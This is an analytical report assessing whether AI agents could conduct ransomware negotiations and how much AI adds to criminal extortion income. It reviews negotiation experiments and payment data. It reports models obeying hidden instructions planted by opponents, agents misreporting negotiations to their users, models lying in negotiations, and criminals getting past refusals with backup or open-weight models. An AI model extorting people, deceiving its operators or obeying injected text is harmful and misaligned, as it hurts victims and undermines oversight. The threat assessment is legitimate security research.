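A current language model could probably conduct a ransom negotiation from the first message to the payment instructions, at least with a victim who was prepared to pay. The evidence comes from experiments in which models negotiated over cars, tenancies and job offers, so it shows that they can bargain but not that they can make people pay a criminal. The exchange also depends on more than conversation, because the victim has to trust the attacker's promise and somebody has to turn the payment into money the criminals can use.

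### Experiments on AI bargaining

Early models bargained badly. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people tried to buy a car from a model. It opened high and conceded in small steps, but it accepted almost anything the buyers told it. When some buyers invented faults in the car, the model broke its price limit. In one extreme case, a false accusation led it to give the buyer a large sum of money and keep the car.

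In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested six models that were widely used at the time. In each game, two models negotiated over one or two issues, such as a monthly rent, for at most ten rounds, and earned nothing if they failed to agree. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, Claude 2 agreed most often, in 61% of games. GPT-4 followed instructions best but agreed in only 28%. Against other models, the weaker GPT-3.5 did best overall. When it reached a deal on a single contested issue, it took 61% of the value at stake, compared with 46% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was expensive to use, so its results come from only about 15 runs of each game.

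Researchers at MIT then ran a much larger competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less from each, while domineering agents got more from the deals they closed. The agent with the best overall record prepared at length before negotiating and reached agreement 81% of the time. The agent that claimed the most value tricked its opponents into revealing their positions, and those opponents rated it among the worst to deal with.

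#### Agents that trade for users

An agent authorized to spend someone's money can do more damage than one playing a game. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell 50 real products under five budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For the stronger o3, the rates were 2.7% and 0.5%. Some buyers disclosed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price. Others kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

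An extortionist resembles the seller in this experiment, and the seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but closed too few deals to earn the most in total, and an extortionist that made the same mistake would also lose income.

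In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, made 186 sales of real goods worth just over $4,000 in total, without a human approving any of them. In parallel runs, the company gave some people the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. People with the weaker agent didn't notice that they had done worse.

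Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Project Deal, whereas different sets of instructions led to very different results in the competition. The two findings are compatible because the competitors spent days refining detailed instructions for a small model, while Anthropic's employees stated a preference in an interview of less than ten minutes. A gang would probably gain more from using a better model than from telling its current one to bargain aggressively.

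#### Results from 2026

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) compared models with students who had just taken a negotiation course at an American business school. Its data include more than 25,000 negotiations among 13 models, plus 144 sessions in which a student faced an agent. GPT-5 matched or beat the students, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The comparison favours AI somewhat, because the researchers first excluded models that failed to walk away from hopeless deals or to complete a complicated one.

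More capable models get more out of a negotiation. When models bargained with each other over supply contracts in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable ones realised more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that would have left them worse off. But models can still ask for too little. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a study in which groups of people and groups of models earned similar totals. The models made cautious offers that the others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. An extortion agent that made similarly cautious demands would settle for less than it could have got.

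Training a model to bargain can change that habit. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models had to buy from sellers who begged or insulted them. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from one of these manipulative sellers, but a far smaller model trained to bargain still made a profit. A general model's weakness under pressure is therefore poor evidence of what a determined criminal could build.

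Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured how much an agent loses by negotiating alone. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models, and in half of them one agent could consult a user. Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average, and 35.8% more in the game closest to a ransom, where a buyer and a seller settle one price. They gained nothing when the user always left the decision to them.

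This appears to favour grade 2, where a human decides, over grade 3. But the "user" in these experiments was another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so an operator might get the same benefit without a human by having a second agent advise the first.

### How a ransom differs from a sale

In most of these games, both sides gain from a deal and know it. An extortion victim pays to undo or prevent harm by the attacker, and many victims have backups or refuse on principle. Students and agents in *PieArena* reached a deal in about 92% of their sessions, whereas most victims in Hack and Wu's data and the Dutch studies paid nothing. A success rate from a market game therefore can't predict a payment rate. The benefits of a friendly manner may not carry over either, since a victim who resents the attacker may find friendliness insulting.

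The extortionist must also make the victim believe the threat. In the games, the rules establish what each side loses if talks fail, but an attacker has to establish this during the conversation, for example by sharing a sample of the stolen files. Bluffing is less promising than giving proof. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested how 17 open-weight models bargained for a customer against a scripted opponent. The opponent's false deadlines and invented legal limits had no measurable effect on how often the models served the customer properly. Pan and colleagues found that agents that made misleading claims earned no more than those that didn't. Neither result covers a bluff by someone who has already proved that the danger is real.

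A specialist who replies for the victim is a tougher opponent than a student or a model. The specialist may have dealt with the same gang before and can compare its behaviour across cases. Liu points out that an agent's pattern of concessions can reveal its limit even if the agent never states it. Copies of one agent would probably concede in similar ways, so a company that handled 20 cases involving them could learn roughly what that limit is. A human gang has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its negotiators differ.

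Ransom talks also last much longer than the experiments allow.

| Experiment | Who replied to the model | Longest negotiation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Another model | 10 rounds |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | Another model | 30 rounds |
| Zhu, Cui and colleagues | Models and business students | 6 rounds |
| Liu | A scripted program | 10 turns |

Victims in the published ransom transcripts paid most often in chats of more than 100 messages. A current model can answer at any hour and easily remember a chat that long, because it can reread all of it before each reply. Avoiding mistakes is harder, because the chance of making at least one grows with the length of the chat. If one message in 100 contained a serious error, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 6% in a conversation of six messages and 63% in a conversation of 100.

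The minimum acceptable offer can also change during a long negotiation. In 30% of Liu's situations, the customer raised it partway through. Of the agreements that models reached after such a change, 13% met the old minimum but not the new one. A ransom agent would face similar changes whenever a deadline passed or the operator revised the price.

### Chatbots advertised to criminals

At least one criminal service has offered an AI negotiator. In June 2025, someone using the name "$$$" announced a ransomware service called GLOBAL GROUP on RAMP, a Russian crime forum. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* describes the service's negotiation panel as having AI chatbots that automate messages and put psychological pressure on victims. Picus Security examined the gang's malware and technical data that had leaked, and concluded that the service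 had very few new features.

Published descriptions of the chatbot fit different autonomy grades. *GLOBAL GROUP* (Büyükkaya, 2025), a report for the security company EclecticIQ, lists AI-driven negotiation and a mobile control panel as support for affiliates. CyberInsider, drawing on EclecticIQ's research, reports that the bots let affiliates who don't speak English deal with victims. Such a tool could be a translator, which would put it at grade 1. Notebookcheck, citing the news site Axios, describes a system that checks an encrypted sample file, makes the opening ransom demand by itself and involves a person only when the conversation becomes difficult. If that is accurate, the routine part of the negotiation is at grade 3.

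These are mostly descriptions of a product whose seller had reason to exaggerate. Cybersecurity Help's *New ransomware outfit GLOBAL GROUP emerges as rebrand of BlackLock operation* reports that the same person had run two earlier ransomware campaigns and was trying to attract affiliates by offering them 80% of each ransom. IT Brew's *ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025) also describes the service as something criminals were promoting. GLOBAL GROUP claimed 17 victims in the United States, Britain, Australia and Brazil. That suggests the service was operating, but a victim count can't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

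To prove that an agent negotiated without a human, investigators would need to match a victim's chat with server records showing which replies went out without a person's approval. The chat alone would rarely be enough, because replies from prepared templates can look much the same. The remark about GPT and Claude in The Gentlemen's leaked chats is better evidence of what criminals actually do, though it is only grade 1.

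AI negotiation could also become common without any service advertising it, because an affiliate can paste a victim's message into any chatbot and copy out a reply. Investigators who look for such advertisements may therefore miss it.

### The promise problem

A ransom victim pays before the attacker delivers anything, and the attacker may never deliver, so any doubt about the attacker lowers the amount the victim should be willing to pay. Suppose a working decryption key is worth $600,000 to a victim who thinks there is a 50% chance of receiving it. Leaving aside attitudes to risk and to crime, the victim should pay at most 0.5 × $600,000, or $300,000.

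Once a victim has paid, the attacker gains nothing more from that victim by supplying the promised key, but withholding it could deter later victims from paying. Supplying the key makes commercial sense if it costs less than the future income that a broken promise would lose. Zhang and colleagues analysed this as a multi-stage game and concluded that reputation matters to both sides. But the incentive works only if later victims hear what happened and the attacker expects to keep trading under the same name.

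An attacker who promises to restore files may be unable to do it. Well-built software could make this less likely by storing every key in the same way, decrypting a few test files on request and releasing the right key when a payment arrived. It would also avoid the failures that occur when human attackers lose interest after being paid or quarrel with an affiliate over the money. But one fault in the software would affect every victim, and a careless agent can do worse, as JADEPUFFER's did when it lost its only key. Incident-response companies see many cases, so if the keys didn't work, they would soon warn their clients.

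Automation can hardly show that an attacker is willing to keep a promise to delete data. Even an honest agent that always deletes its own copy can't guarantee that the operator, or anyone else with access to the files, will do the same.

A new operation also has no record of delivering decryption keys to victims who pay. If victims thought it half as likely to deliver as an established gang, it could charge at most half as much for the same key. It could build a reputation by keeping its word, but only after several victims had taken the risk and somebody had published the results. An agent working for an existing ransomware service could use that service's name instead, but this would help only while people trusted the name. GLOBAL GROUP, for example, apparently took a new name to rebuild trust among criminals, according to Cybersecurity Help.

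A model's own reputation could not solve the problem either. Thousands of people can run the same open-weight model, so a victim would learn nothing about one criminal from the model having kept its promises for another.

An attacker that has encrypted a victim's files can partly make up for having no track record by decrypting some of them as a trial. If the trial succeeds, a desperate victim may pay an attacker it has never heard of.

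### Weaknesses of an automated negotiator

#### Manipulation

An opponent can also use its messages to attack an AI negotiator. Liu tested each model in 205 situations, each with seven versions of the opponent. Depending on the model, the negotiator disclosed its customer's secret limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. When the opponent hid an instruction in its message, models obeyed it in 5% to 57% of cases. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model overall, seldom revealed the limit but obeyed the hidden instruction a quarter of the time.

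Such mistakes can be expensive. In Liu's tests, a simple rule-based program gained 70% of the best achievable result, but it gained nothing when Liu added one sentence that revealed the program's limit. That is a worst case, because the scripted opponent exploited every slip. Liu notes that today's models often fail to use a limit they have learned, though a professional negotiator probably would use it.

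Liu tested only open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters and kept their reasoning off or low, so stronger models might do much better. The weaker models still matter because a criminal can run them without a provider monitoring their use. Ordinary software can also prevent some errors. When Liu added code to check one model's binding decisions, it prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but the model kept revealing secrets because the code didn't check its messages.

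Ordinary lies can also mislead an agent. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), another model scored the bargainers, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. With GLM 5.2 as the scorer, the better-informed side averaged between 0.9 and 1.9 for honesty, and the less-informed side between 1.7 and 2.6 for credulity. Recent models thus mislead others readily and are not especially suspicious themselves. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) adds, from earlier research, that people can exploit models simply by persisting. An extortion agent would hear many claims of poverty, some of them true, and would lose money if it either believed them all or rejected them all, since some victims could pay only a little.

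#### Invented facts

Estimates of how often models make false statements vary widely with the definition. Zhu, Cui and colleagues report lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much lower rates for xAI's models. Pan and colleagues counted narrower faults, such as misstating an earlier offer or inventing a rival buyer, and found them in 2.6% of negotiations without a user and 5.5% of those with one.

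Agents sometimes make things up for no purpose. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a dog apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. A ransom victim who received such a message would realise they were probably dealing with a machine. Inventing a stolen file would damage the extortion attempt more, because the victim could look for the original, find that it didn't exist, and doubt the rest of the threat.

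Agents can also mislead their operators. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, agents misreported the negotiation to their user in 13% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 46% of its negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.3%. A criminal who approved settlements based on an agent's summaries might accept an offer the victim never made. Grade 2 therefore gives the human less control than it seems to, unless they read the chat.

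#### Refusal

A model that runs on its developer's servers may refuse to write a threat, or the developer may close the account during a negotiation. The victim would then receive no reply, possibly after deciding to pay. Refusals are not reliable protection, since Claude wrote ransom notes in the GTG-2002 case, but an operation that needs 100 consecutive replies is more likely to be interrupted by one than an operation that needs a single note. A gang can keep a second model ready, as Aur0ra's use of several companies' models suggests, or run an open-weight model and accept its weaknesses.

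### Collecting the money

Receiving cryptocurrency is easy to automate. Without AI, a program can create a separate address for each victim, watch the public ledger for the payment and release a decryption key. But the laboratory prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) stopped at the notice to the victim, before collecting payment.

Agents in the trading experiments didn't handle the final exchange either. In Project Deal, they agreed on every sale, but people brought in the goods and Anthropic settled the balances with gift cards. Only at that stage did one employee discover that his agent had bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

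An agent that controlled a wallet would also be a target for thieves. The car-selling model that handed money to a buyer in 2023 had only imaginary funds, but an agent with a real wallet could lose every ransom it had collected if someone tricked it once. It would have little protection against a dishonest launderer, because it couldn't go to the police and might have no gang to make threats on its behalf.

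Turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually requires an account at an exchange, and many exchanges check their customers' identities. An agent would need stolen or borrowed documents, a complicit exchange or a person willing to act for it. It could avoid converting the ransom by spending the cryptocurrency directly on servers, stolen logins and other criminal services. That could keep an operation running, but an operator who wanted to live on the proceeds would still have to convert them.

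The need for a human to cash out weakens the whole-business claim more than the one-person claim. One person can convert the proceeds of many ransoms together, so cashing out takes little of an operator's time and would hardly limit the number of victims, though it would leave the police with a person to find.

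## Estimating how much AI adds to criminal income

An extortion operation's income depends on how many organisations it attacks, how many of them pay, how much they pay and what the operation costs to run:

income = *N* × *r* × *P* − *C*

Here *N* is the number of attacks, *r* is the payment rate (the share of victims who pay), *P* is the average payment and *C* is the total cost. Uplift is the amount that AI adds to this income.

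AI could move any of the four terms in either direction.

| Term | How AI could raise income | How AI could lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Agents break into more networks, and one person can handle more negotiations | Defenders use AI to find and fix flaws first |
| Payment rate | Threats based on the victim's own documents are more credible | Lost keys, invented claims and the lack of a track record lead victims to refuse |
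| Average payment | Attackers estimate more accurately what each victim would pay | An automated negotiator asks for too little or falls for a trick |
| Costs | Agents replace paid labour | The operator pays for the models and for their mistakes |

The terms also affect one another. An agent that doubles the number of attacks by targeting better-prepared companies will lower the payment rate, so adding up separate estimates for each term would overstate the total.

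### How often victims pay

Nobody has a complete list of attacks, so every published payment rate describes a particular group of victims. One of the longest series comes from the casework of Coveware, which the software company Veeam owns. The first-quarter edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that the share of Coveware's clients who paid fell from 77% in 2019 to 23% in early 2026. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) put the rate for the third quarter of 2025 at 23%, a record low at the time, and it has since gone lower.

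| Quarter | All clients who paid | Data-only victims who paid | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 19% | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | 25% | $591,988 | $325,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | not given | $680,081 | $300,750 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | 15% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |

Changes of a few percentage points in this table mean little. At the end of 2025, data-only victims apparently paid more often than victims with encrypted files, the opposite of what Coveware expects. The most likely reason is the small number of cases. The industry shares that Coveware published for the second quarter of 2026 (17.2%, 14.1%, 13.1% and so on) are all consistent with a total of 99 cases. If the payment rate covers the same cases, about 19 clients paid, and a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 28% could produce that result by chance.

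Sophos reports a much higher figure. Of the 1,214 organisations in its 2026 survey whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48% paid. Those that paid were about 27% of all 2,158 organisations surveyed. This is close to Coveware's rate, but partly by coincidence, because 41% of those surveyed had stopped the attack in time and had little reason to pay. Among the rest, nearly half paid, about twice Coveware's rate. One obvious difference between the two groups is that Coveware's clients have hired a company that recommends not paying as the starting position.

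The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis put the share of ransoms paid in 2025 at "potentially" 28% in its 2026 report, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. The company appears to have compared payments on the blockchain with the victims that gangs claim on their leak sites. *Ransomware payments at record low*, in Computing, gives Chainalysis' earlier figures as 78.9% for 2022 and 63.8% for 2024, so the share fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025. Coveware's average fell only from about 30% to 24% over the same period.

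Victims probably didn't change their behaviour as abruptly as Chainalysis' figures imply. Claimed attacks rose 50% in 2025, but some of the claims were false. Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. Each false claim lowers the apparent payment rate even though no real victim has refused to pay.

Two other counts are similar. Verizon's 2026 breach report found that 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay (Trent, 2026, *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*). Among GuidePoint Security's negotiation clients, the share who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*).

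GuidePoint's cases also show that the terms of the formula can move in opposite directions. The number of cases rose from 18 to 29, and the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. But only about six clients paid, compared with nine a year earlier, so the total the attackers received fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million.

### How much they pay

Estimates of the typical payment differ even more than estimates of the payment rate. The median was $59,556 in Chainalysis' 2025 data and $769,000 in Sophos' survey, about 13 times as much. Coveware's quarterly medians fall between them.

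The main reason is that each source covers different victims. Blockchain data can include a small shop that pays a few thousand dollars and never tells anyone. Sophos interviews organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, and its median for those with revenue under $50 million was only $50,000. *Showing the Receipts* found a median of $254,000 and a mean of $905,000 across 1,013 payment addresses. But the rule that produced the largest group of those addresses excluded any that had received less than one bitcoin, which removed most small ransoms from the averages.

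The worldwide total is uncertain too. Chainalysis first estimated that gangs received $813 million in 2024, then raised this to $892 million as it identified more payments. It expects its 2025 figure of $820 million to grow in the same way. American financial firms must report suspicious payments to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. FinCEN (2025) counted more than $2.1 billion in ransomware payments from 2022 to 2024, or about $500,000 per incident. Its figures imply roughly $620 million for 2022, more than the $567 million Chainalysis estimated for the whole world that year.

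These uncertainties limit what we can learn about AI from the totals. If AI raised every gang's income by 10%, the increase would be about $82 million a year, almost the same as Chainalysis' $79 million revision of its 2024 estimate. Even a precise total would not show how much AI added, because none of these sources separates attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

### How Silent Ransom raised the average

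Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the average payment in Coveware's cases nearly tripled while the median halved. Coveware attributes the higher average mainly to a few very large payments, many of them from Silent Ransom's campaign against prominent law firms, so it is weak evidence that AI helped attackers price their demands better.

People ran that campaign by telephoning employees, posing as IT support and talking them into handing over passwords or remote access. Some also walked into law offices, pretended to be doing routine maintenance and copied files from the firms' computers. In October, Coveware warned senior partners that gangs were using the profile pages on their firms' websites to prepare personalized calls, and predicted that the campaign would affect most of America's 100 largest law firms before it ended.

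A few such victims are enough to change the average. Suppose that each law firm paid $7.7 million, the average in the gang's unverified list, and that other payments stayed at the first-quarter average of about $680,000. If one payer in six were a law firm, the average would rise to about $1.9 million. In a quarter with 19 payments, that is about three firms. Such large payments hardly affect the median, which fell because the typical payer was paying less.

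In February 2026, Coveware wrote that data theft alone rarely leads to large settlements, and this is still true of most victims. Silent Ransom found an exception by targeting law firms, which paid because their files contained clients' secrets. If the gang's claim of $207 million in six months is roughly right, one group of people making phone calls collected a quarter as much as Chainalysis traced to all ransomware gangs in 2025.

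### What Qilin's payments show

GuidePoint Security used TRM Labs' data to compare the payments one gang, Qilin, received with the victims on its leak site. Qilin listed more victims than any other ransomware service in the second quarter of 2026.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments identified | 65 | 43 |
| Victims listed | 326 | 659 |
| Average payment | $413,000 | $463,000 |
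| Total | $26.8 million | $19.9 million |
| Payments per 100 victims listed | 20 | 6.5 |

The payers and the listed victims are largely different organisations, because paying usually keeps a victim off the site, so the last row is not a payment rate. If none of the payers appeared on the site, the gang's known victims would number 391 in the first period and 702 in the second, and the payment rates would be 17% and 6%. Even these rates are approximate, because the site may contain false claims and omit some victims who refused to pay, and analysts miss some payments. Payments also arrive months after the attacks, and analysts have had less time to trace recent payments.

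Qilin listed twice as many victims but collected about a quarter less money. The direction of this change is more reliable than its size, because no plausible correction for payers missing from the site would reverse it. GuidePoint attributes the decline to more of Qilin's attacks failing to destroy backups or lock the whole network, possibly because its experienced affiliates have left. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the wider market, with a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, more gangs active and fewer victims paying.

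Qilin might have collected even less without AI, so AI may still have helped it. But the data make it hard to believe that AI has already multiplied the income of established gangs, since some other cause would have had to reduce that income by even more.

### Four scenarios

Consider an operation that attacks 100 organisations, of which 20% pay an average of $300,000. These are round numbers close to Coveware's recent figures.

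| Scenario | Attacks | Payment rate | Average payment | Income before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20% | $300,000 | $6 million |
| Payments rise by a fifth | 100 | 20% | $360,000 | $7.2 million |
| Attacks double and the rate falls | 200 | 12% | $300,000 | $7.2 million |
| Distrust halves the rate | 100 | 10% | $300,000 | $3 million |

Better pricing could plausibly raise payments by a fifth, but the calculation assumes that no victim refuses because of the higher price.

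Criminal income is a poor measure of the harm that more attacks would do. In the scenario with twice as many attacks, the operation receives 24 payments instead of 20. If the original 100 victims still pay at 20%, only 4% of the additional 100 do. An operator with cheap agents could accept that rate, but the other 96 victims would still have suffered a break-in. If each additional victim spent $375,000 on recovery, the median in Sophos' survey, together they would spend $37.5 million, while the criminals would earn another $1.2 million.

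The gang CL0P has already stolen data from many companies at once to extort them, without any reported use of AI. Coveware estimates that its 2021 campaign affected at least 100 organisations and that close to 25% paid. In 2023, a campaign through the file-transfer program MOVEit affected 2,000 to 3,000 organisations, but only about 2.5% paid. The later campaign therefore had at least 20 times as many victims but only two or three times as many payers, perhaps 50 to 75 compared with about 25. In 2024 the gang struck several hundred more organisations through another product, and Coveware recorded no payments.

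CL0P's experience suggests that mass attacks can earn more for a while, but that victims learn they have little reason to pay. Companies found they could work out for themselves what the gang had taken, and their lawyers came to see payment as pointless. AI could speed up this learning by making such attacks more common. The MOVEit campaign is only a rough guide to what agents would do, because agents could study each victim separately and could also encrypt files, which would put more pressure on victims than CL0P did.

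The scenario in which distrust halves the rate is the least certain, because no data compare how victims respond to human and automated attackers. The loss could be smaller if victims never learned that the attacker was automated, or larger if one agent became known for losing keys. If distrust also halved the rate in the scenario with 200 attacks, the operation would earn $3.6 million, well below the starting point, despite doing twice as much damage.

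### Labour, access and model fees

The scenarios leave out costs, and labour savings are the best-supported benefit of AI. But these savings add little to the profit of a gang that collects large ransoms. Suppose the operation in the example spends a tenth of its $6 million on hackers, negotiators and people to sort files. If AI halved that bill, the gang would save $300,000, as much as one more paying victim would bring in.

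Falling model prices would save criminals even less. In the card-theft campaign that Sela reconstructed, agents cost about $25 per compromised company. At that price, 100 attacks would cost $2,500. Reading stolen files and negotiating would add to this, but even 20 times that amount would be under 1% of the ransom income.

The average price of access to a victim's network has also fallen, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the company Darkweb IQ that Chainalysis quotes. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall partly to AI-assisted tools and partly to a glut of stolen passwords. Access with administrator rights still sells at a premium. Over 100 attacks, the lower price would save about $99,000, or less than 2% of the income in the example. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, compared with $820 million in ransoms,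 so cheaper access can add much to income only by making more attacks possible.

Some overheads are harder to automate. Coveware says ransomware services came to pay for data storage, call centres that harass victims, and hosting companies that ignore police complaints. An agent could make the calls, but the service would still need somewhere to store the stolen files. A service's largest expense is the affiliates' share, which at Qilin is 80–85% of each ransom. A service that could replace its affiliates with agents would keep at least five times as much per ransom, provided the agents were as good at breaking in. This would mostly move money from one group of criminals to another, so it could greatly increase a service's income without increasing victims' losses.

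### Novices, affiliates and established gangs

The same AI tool can add more to some criminals' incomes than to others'. The estimates below use recent payment data for incomes before AI where possible. The changes due to AI are assumptions, chosen to show how the gains could compare between criminals.

| Attacker | Income without AI | Assumed effect of AI | Income with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
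| Novice | $2,500 | 14 attacks instead of one | $35,000 | $32,500 |
| Affiliate | $960,000 | Half as many attacks again, with a lower payment rate on the extra ones | $1.2 million | $240,000 |
| Established gang and its affiliates | $20 million | Income rises by 10% | $22 million | $2 million |

#### Novices

The novice in the table attacks small firms, 5% of which pay $50,000 each. The 14 attacks match the number of companies that the young hacker using Claude and Codex broke into. The novice's expected income rises fourteenfold, but from almost nothing. The 14 attacks together would bring in less than one payment on average, so many novices would earn nothing. About 2,500 such novices would add 10% to the worldwide total.

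The assumed 5% is lower than Coveware's rate for data-only extortion because beginners are less credible than gangs. The second-quarter edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) says that a lone attacker may be improvising, exaggerating what they hold or unable to deliver what they promise. In such cases, Coveware advises moving slowly, testing the attacker's samples and not overreacting to deadlines. Someone whose AI has written a fluent threat would still have to pass those tests.

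Even so, one-person and small-group operations rose from 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025 to 17% in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the rise is due to the gang Akira's share falling from 34% to 8%. With Akira's cases excluded, the share of small operations still doubled, from about 9% to 18%. AI may have helped them, but so could leaked ransomware code or disputes that led gang members to work on their own. The category also includes experienced criminals, and counting cases doesn't show how much the attackers earned.

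#### Affiliates

The affiliate attacks 20 organisations a year, roughly the number that CloudSEK found in the Aur0ra affiliate's files. A fifth of them pay $300,000 each, and the affiliate keeps 80%. AI frees enough time for ten more attacks a year, but the extra targets are less promising and only one in ten of them pays, so the affiliate's income rises by a quarter.

That gain depends on time limiting how many attacks the affiliate can carry out. An affiliate who waits weeks for a good way into a company would get more free time from an AI negotiator, but hardly any more money. If half the extra attacks never happened, the gain would fall to about 13%.

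AI could also help an affiliate leave the ransomware service and keep the 15–20% of each ransom that the service takes. Data-only extortionists already work without encryption software, and GuidePoint Security notes that they have fewer partners to pay as a result. Keeping the whole ransom would raise the affiliate's income by 18–25% for the same number of payments. But the affiliate would lose the use of the service's name, and if that reduced payments by more than 15–20%, the affiliate would earn more by staying.

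#### Established gangs

An established gang gains the least in proportion to its income because it already has negotiators, researches its victims and varies its prices. The table's $20 million is close to what GuidePoint traced to Qilin in six months. A 10% gain on the table's figure is $2 million, far more than the novice or the affiliate gains from AI.

The 10% figure could be much too low if AI gave the gang new ways to break into networks. Akira collected more than $42 million from 78 payments in the first half of 2025, largely because its affiliates had exploited a flaw in SonicWall's remote-access devices to steal passwords. Without a similar opportunity, it received $8.7 million from 39 payments in the first half of 2026. The flaw may therefore have added over $30 million to Akira's income in half a year, more than a gang could plausibly save on negotiators.

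Such flaws used to be expensive to find. The one CL0P used in 2021 reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Veeam puts the cost of finding a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system with Anthropic's Mythos model at about $20,000. This comparison overstates the benefit to attackers, because a flaw in OpenBSD doesn't open thousands of companies to extortion, and a gang also needs working attack code and a model that will help. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. In Sophos' surveys, the share of ransomware attacks that began with an exploited flaw fell from 32% in the 2025 edition to 18% in 2026, and Sophos thinks defenders' use of AI may be part of the reason. Established gangs' incomes will probably depend more on which side finds flaws first than on how well AI bargains.

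### A productivity tool or a new market?

GuidePoint Security describes AI as a productivity tool that makes criminals' repeatable work easier but seldom lets them do anything new. On this view, the barrier to entry falls gradually and income changes slowly. The payment data fit this view well, since income isn't rising even though attacks are increasing, and the largest recent changes in income have human explanations, such as Silent Ransom's telephone calls and Akira's use of stolen passwords.

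The opposing view is that cheap automation changes which victims are worth attacking. Suppose a person's work on one attack is worth $2,000 and 5% of small victims pay. The attack is profitable only if the average payment is above $40,000. If an agent does the work for $25 and the operator buys access at the average price of $439, the threshold falls to about $9,300. If the agent gains access itself, the threshold falls to $500. Model fees determine whether small victims are worth attacking, though they hardly matter to a gang that collects $300,000 at a time.

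Small victims might also be easier to extort. Corsin Camichel, who runs the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers were moving towards small and medium-sized companies on the assumption that they pay faster. Camichel added that falling payments suggest the attackers are "working harder for diminishing returns". In Coveware's experience, smaller organisations are more likely to pay, but they can't pay much.

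Because payments are low, this market would have to be enormous to matter financially. If 5% of victims paid $5,000, each attack would bring in $250 on average, and adding 10% to the worldwide total would take about 330,000 attacks a year. By comparison, GuidePoint counted 2,279 publicly listed victims in the second quarter of 2026. Attacks on that scale would hurt far more people than one would guess from the income, and many of them would have no lawyer, insurer or negotiator.

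There is little sign so far of a shift toward smaller victims and ransoms. The median victim in Coveware's cases had 200 employees at the end of 2025 and 750 by the second quarter of 2026, and the share with 11 to 100 employees fell from 38% to 18%. Chainalysis' median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, whereas a surge in small ransoms would have lowered it.

A family business facing a $2,000 demand is unlikely to hire Coveware and is too small for Sophos' survey. A gang may not bother to list it on a leak site. If criminals begin extorting many such small victims, early signs are most likely to appear on the blockchain, as a growing number of small payments to addresses that no known gang has used.

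## Tests that would show the capability

No published test appears to measure whether an AI agent can carry out an extortion from stolen files to an agreed payment. An evaluator building one would have to distinguish three properties of a model: ability (what it can do when it tries), compliance (whether it will do it for a user who asks), and propensity (whether it would extort someone unasked).

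A model can have the ability to extort people, a willingness to comply with criminal requests, or a propensity to extort unprompted without having the other two. A model that refuses every criminal request may be an excellent negotiator, and one that threatens people unprompted may be useless at getting money out of them. Which property matters depends on who is using the model. A criminal who runs an open-weight model can train away its refusals, so only the model's ability limits the harm. A criminal who uses a model on its developer's servers also needs it to comply. Propensity matters most to an ordinary company that has given an agent access to its email.

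### What existing tests cover

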